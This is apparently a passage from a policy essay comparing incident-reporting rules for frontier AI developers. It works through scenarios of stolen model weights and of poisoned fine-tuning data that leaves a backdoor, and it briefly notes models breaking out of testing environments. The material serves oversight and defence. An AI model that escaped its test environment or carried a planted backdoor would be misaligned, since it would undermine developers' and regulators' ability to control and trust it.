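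Under the Australian scheme, the assessment may last until day 42. Confirming the theft on day 25 doesn't by itself start the duty to notify, because the developer must also believe that serious harm is likely. The authority hears on day 28 if the developer reaches that belief at once, and on day 45 if it takes the full 30 days. A developer that thinks the thief is only a commercial rival may decide that serious harm is unlikely, and then the authority never hears. Locking out the intruder doesn't qualify as a repair, since the thief still has the file.

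Under the other two designs, the authority learns on day 15 that someone may have stolen the weights. It can warn other developers to look for the same intruder, ask intelligence agencies to search for the copy, and tell the developer and its cloud company to preserve their records. If they normally delete logs after 90 days, the authority has 75 days to save the records of the theft itself, compared with 45 if it hears on day 45. It learns by day 42 that the theft is confirmed.

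The 30 days between day 15 and day 45 also matter because a stolen model's advantage fades, although no authority could recover the weights on either date. If similar models become freely available after about half a year, a month is a sixth of the period in which the theft matters most.

Customers and the public learn of the compromise by day 42 under both staged designs. Hospitals and banks could use the warning to fix known weaknesses in their systems sooner, but the announcement might also attract buyers for the stolen file. The authority should therefore be able to postpone the announcement, as the US Attorney General can postpone listed companies' disclosures.

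### Poisoned data found on day 20

In the second case, an attacker uses a data supplier's account on day 0 to add poisoned examples to a developer's fine-tuning data. The developer plans to release the model on day 40, but a routine check finds the examples on day 20. On day 21, the developer restores a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, whose hash matches the one it recorded at the time. By day 35, it has fine-tuned the model again on clean data.

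Under the Australian scheme, the developer doesn't have to report this attack to anyone outside, because it acted before any harm occurred and made serious harm unlikely. The supplier may be sending the same poisoned examples to other developers, but the authority can't warn them because it doesn't know about the attack.

With staged reports and no exemption, the authority hears on day 23. It can find out who else uses the supplier, and it has 17 days before the release to ask whether the attacker might have got in before the developer saved its "clean" copy. The fuller report is due on day 50, but by then the developer must also tell the public about a version of the model that nobody outside the company has used. The public could do nothing with that information, and the attacker would learn from it that the developer had found the examples. The next developer would also have a reason to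 check its data less carefully.

Under the mixed rule, the authority gets the same reports on the same days, but there is no public notice. If the poisoned examples had come from inside the company and nobody else had used them, the reports would be less useful, but the authority could still check the repair.

Suppose the repair has failed, and a tester finds a backdoor in the released model on day 70. Under the Australian scheme, a new assessment could run until day 100. A well-drafted mixed rule would end the exemption at once and require the developer to tell customers within 72 hours, by day 73. The authority would already have the earlier reports, so it could compare the new evidence with what the developer had said about its repair.

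The mixed rule works best in these two cases. It is only slightly better than staged reporting without an exemption, because the main difference is one unhelpful public notice. It is much better than the Australian scheme, which could leave the authority uninformed in both cases.

### Too many reports

Wei and Heim warn that a low reporting threshold can flood the system with reports of doubtful value. That is less likely with AI developers because few companies train frontier models. The chairs of the EU's code expected it to cover at most 15 companies. If each sent one report a week, the authority would receive 780 a year. CISA expected about 19,000 a year under its 2024 proposal for critical infrastructure.

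The definition could still be too broad. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would require a report every time a model breaks out of its testing environment, which could become routine. Phishing emails and failed logins would be far more common, so a rule should cover attempted thefts only if they had a credible prospect of success, as Moran's bill does. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who started the AI Incident Database, advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, which would also limit the number of reports.

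*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting costs companies relatively little because they pay only when something goes wrong, and the law can require less paperwork for minor incidents. This somewhat understates the cost, since companies also have to keep logs and watch for intruders when nothing is wrong, though a frontier developer should be doing that anyway.

### Reports that help attackers

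Pustozerova and colleagues describe an unusual risk, in which an attacker breaks into a company mainly to make it reveal confidential information in its incident report. Publishing only combined statistics may not prevent this, because a competitor could file carefully crafted reports and work out the details of another company's incident from the totals.

Their main remedy is to separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. The first notice under the mixed rule needs to describe what happened and include any traces that would help other developers find the same intruder, but it can omit a backdoor's trigger or a map of the developer's network. Pustozerova and colleagues also prefer broad categories to free text in standardised reports, although with only 15 companies, readers may learn very little from a category broad enough to hide a company's identity.

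The authority's files would still attract attackers because they would show which developers had unfixed weaknesses, so as few people as possible should be able to read them. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. These members of Congress need to know that a serious theft has occurred, but they probably don't need the technical details.

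### Fear of liability

Companies and individuals often say they don't report partly because they fear liability. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise the developer, though they could use it to prevent a risk to public safety. Victims could still sue if they had independent evidence. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

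Keeping reports out of lawsuits is reasonable, because victims lose no evidence they would otherwise have had. But the limit on regulation goes too far. If a report reveals that a developer kept its weights on a badly protected server, an agency should be able to order better protection without showing that the order meets a public safety exception. Ortega's agency would have this power. A sensible compromise would bar fines based on the report but allow orders to fix the problem.

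### Reasons not to look

If the duty to report begins when a developer suspects a compromise, the developer has a reason to avoid becoming suspicious. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments. If only an assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company benefits from doing them badly or not at all. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies fearing lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

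Besides setting a reporting deadline, the law needs to require a minimum level of monitoring and to treat a compromise as discovered once a diligent developer would have noticed it, as the US health privacy rules do. Espionage cases take a median of 122 days to discover, so keeping access logs for a year would cover most of them, but keeping logs for 90 days would not.

Others can also report what the developer misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A rule could require cloud companies to tell a developer about suspicious access to its weights. It could also let employees report directly to the authority.

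There is some evidence that reporting duties improve security. Kesari found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred unsafe practices. Frontier developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, so a reporting duty might affect them less.

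### Agencies that can't use the reports

Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is the same burden on a company whether or not anyone acts on the report. They worry that reports will stay in state agencies that lack the expertise or authority to deal with national security threats, and they want states to share the reports with the federal government. They also note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, so a report filed in the EU could help American developers.

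Ortega's example of a fast official response is the FAA's closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001, within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The FAA could do this because it had authority over every aircraft there, but no agency has similar control over copies of a stolen model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That power could stop a backdoored model on its developer's servers, but not a copy on a thief's computers.

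An authority dealing with a theft has to rely on warnings, preserved evidence and intelligence work. These require staff who can understand a technical report and know whom to call. Ortega leaves open whether the agency would have the technical capacity to carry out its investigations.
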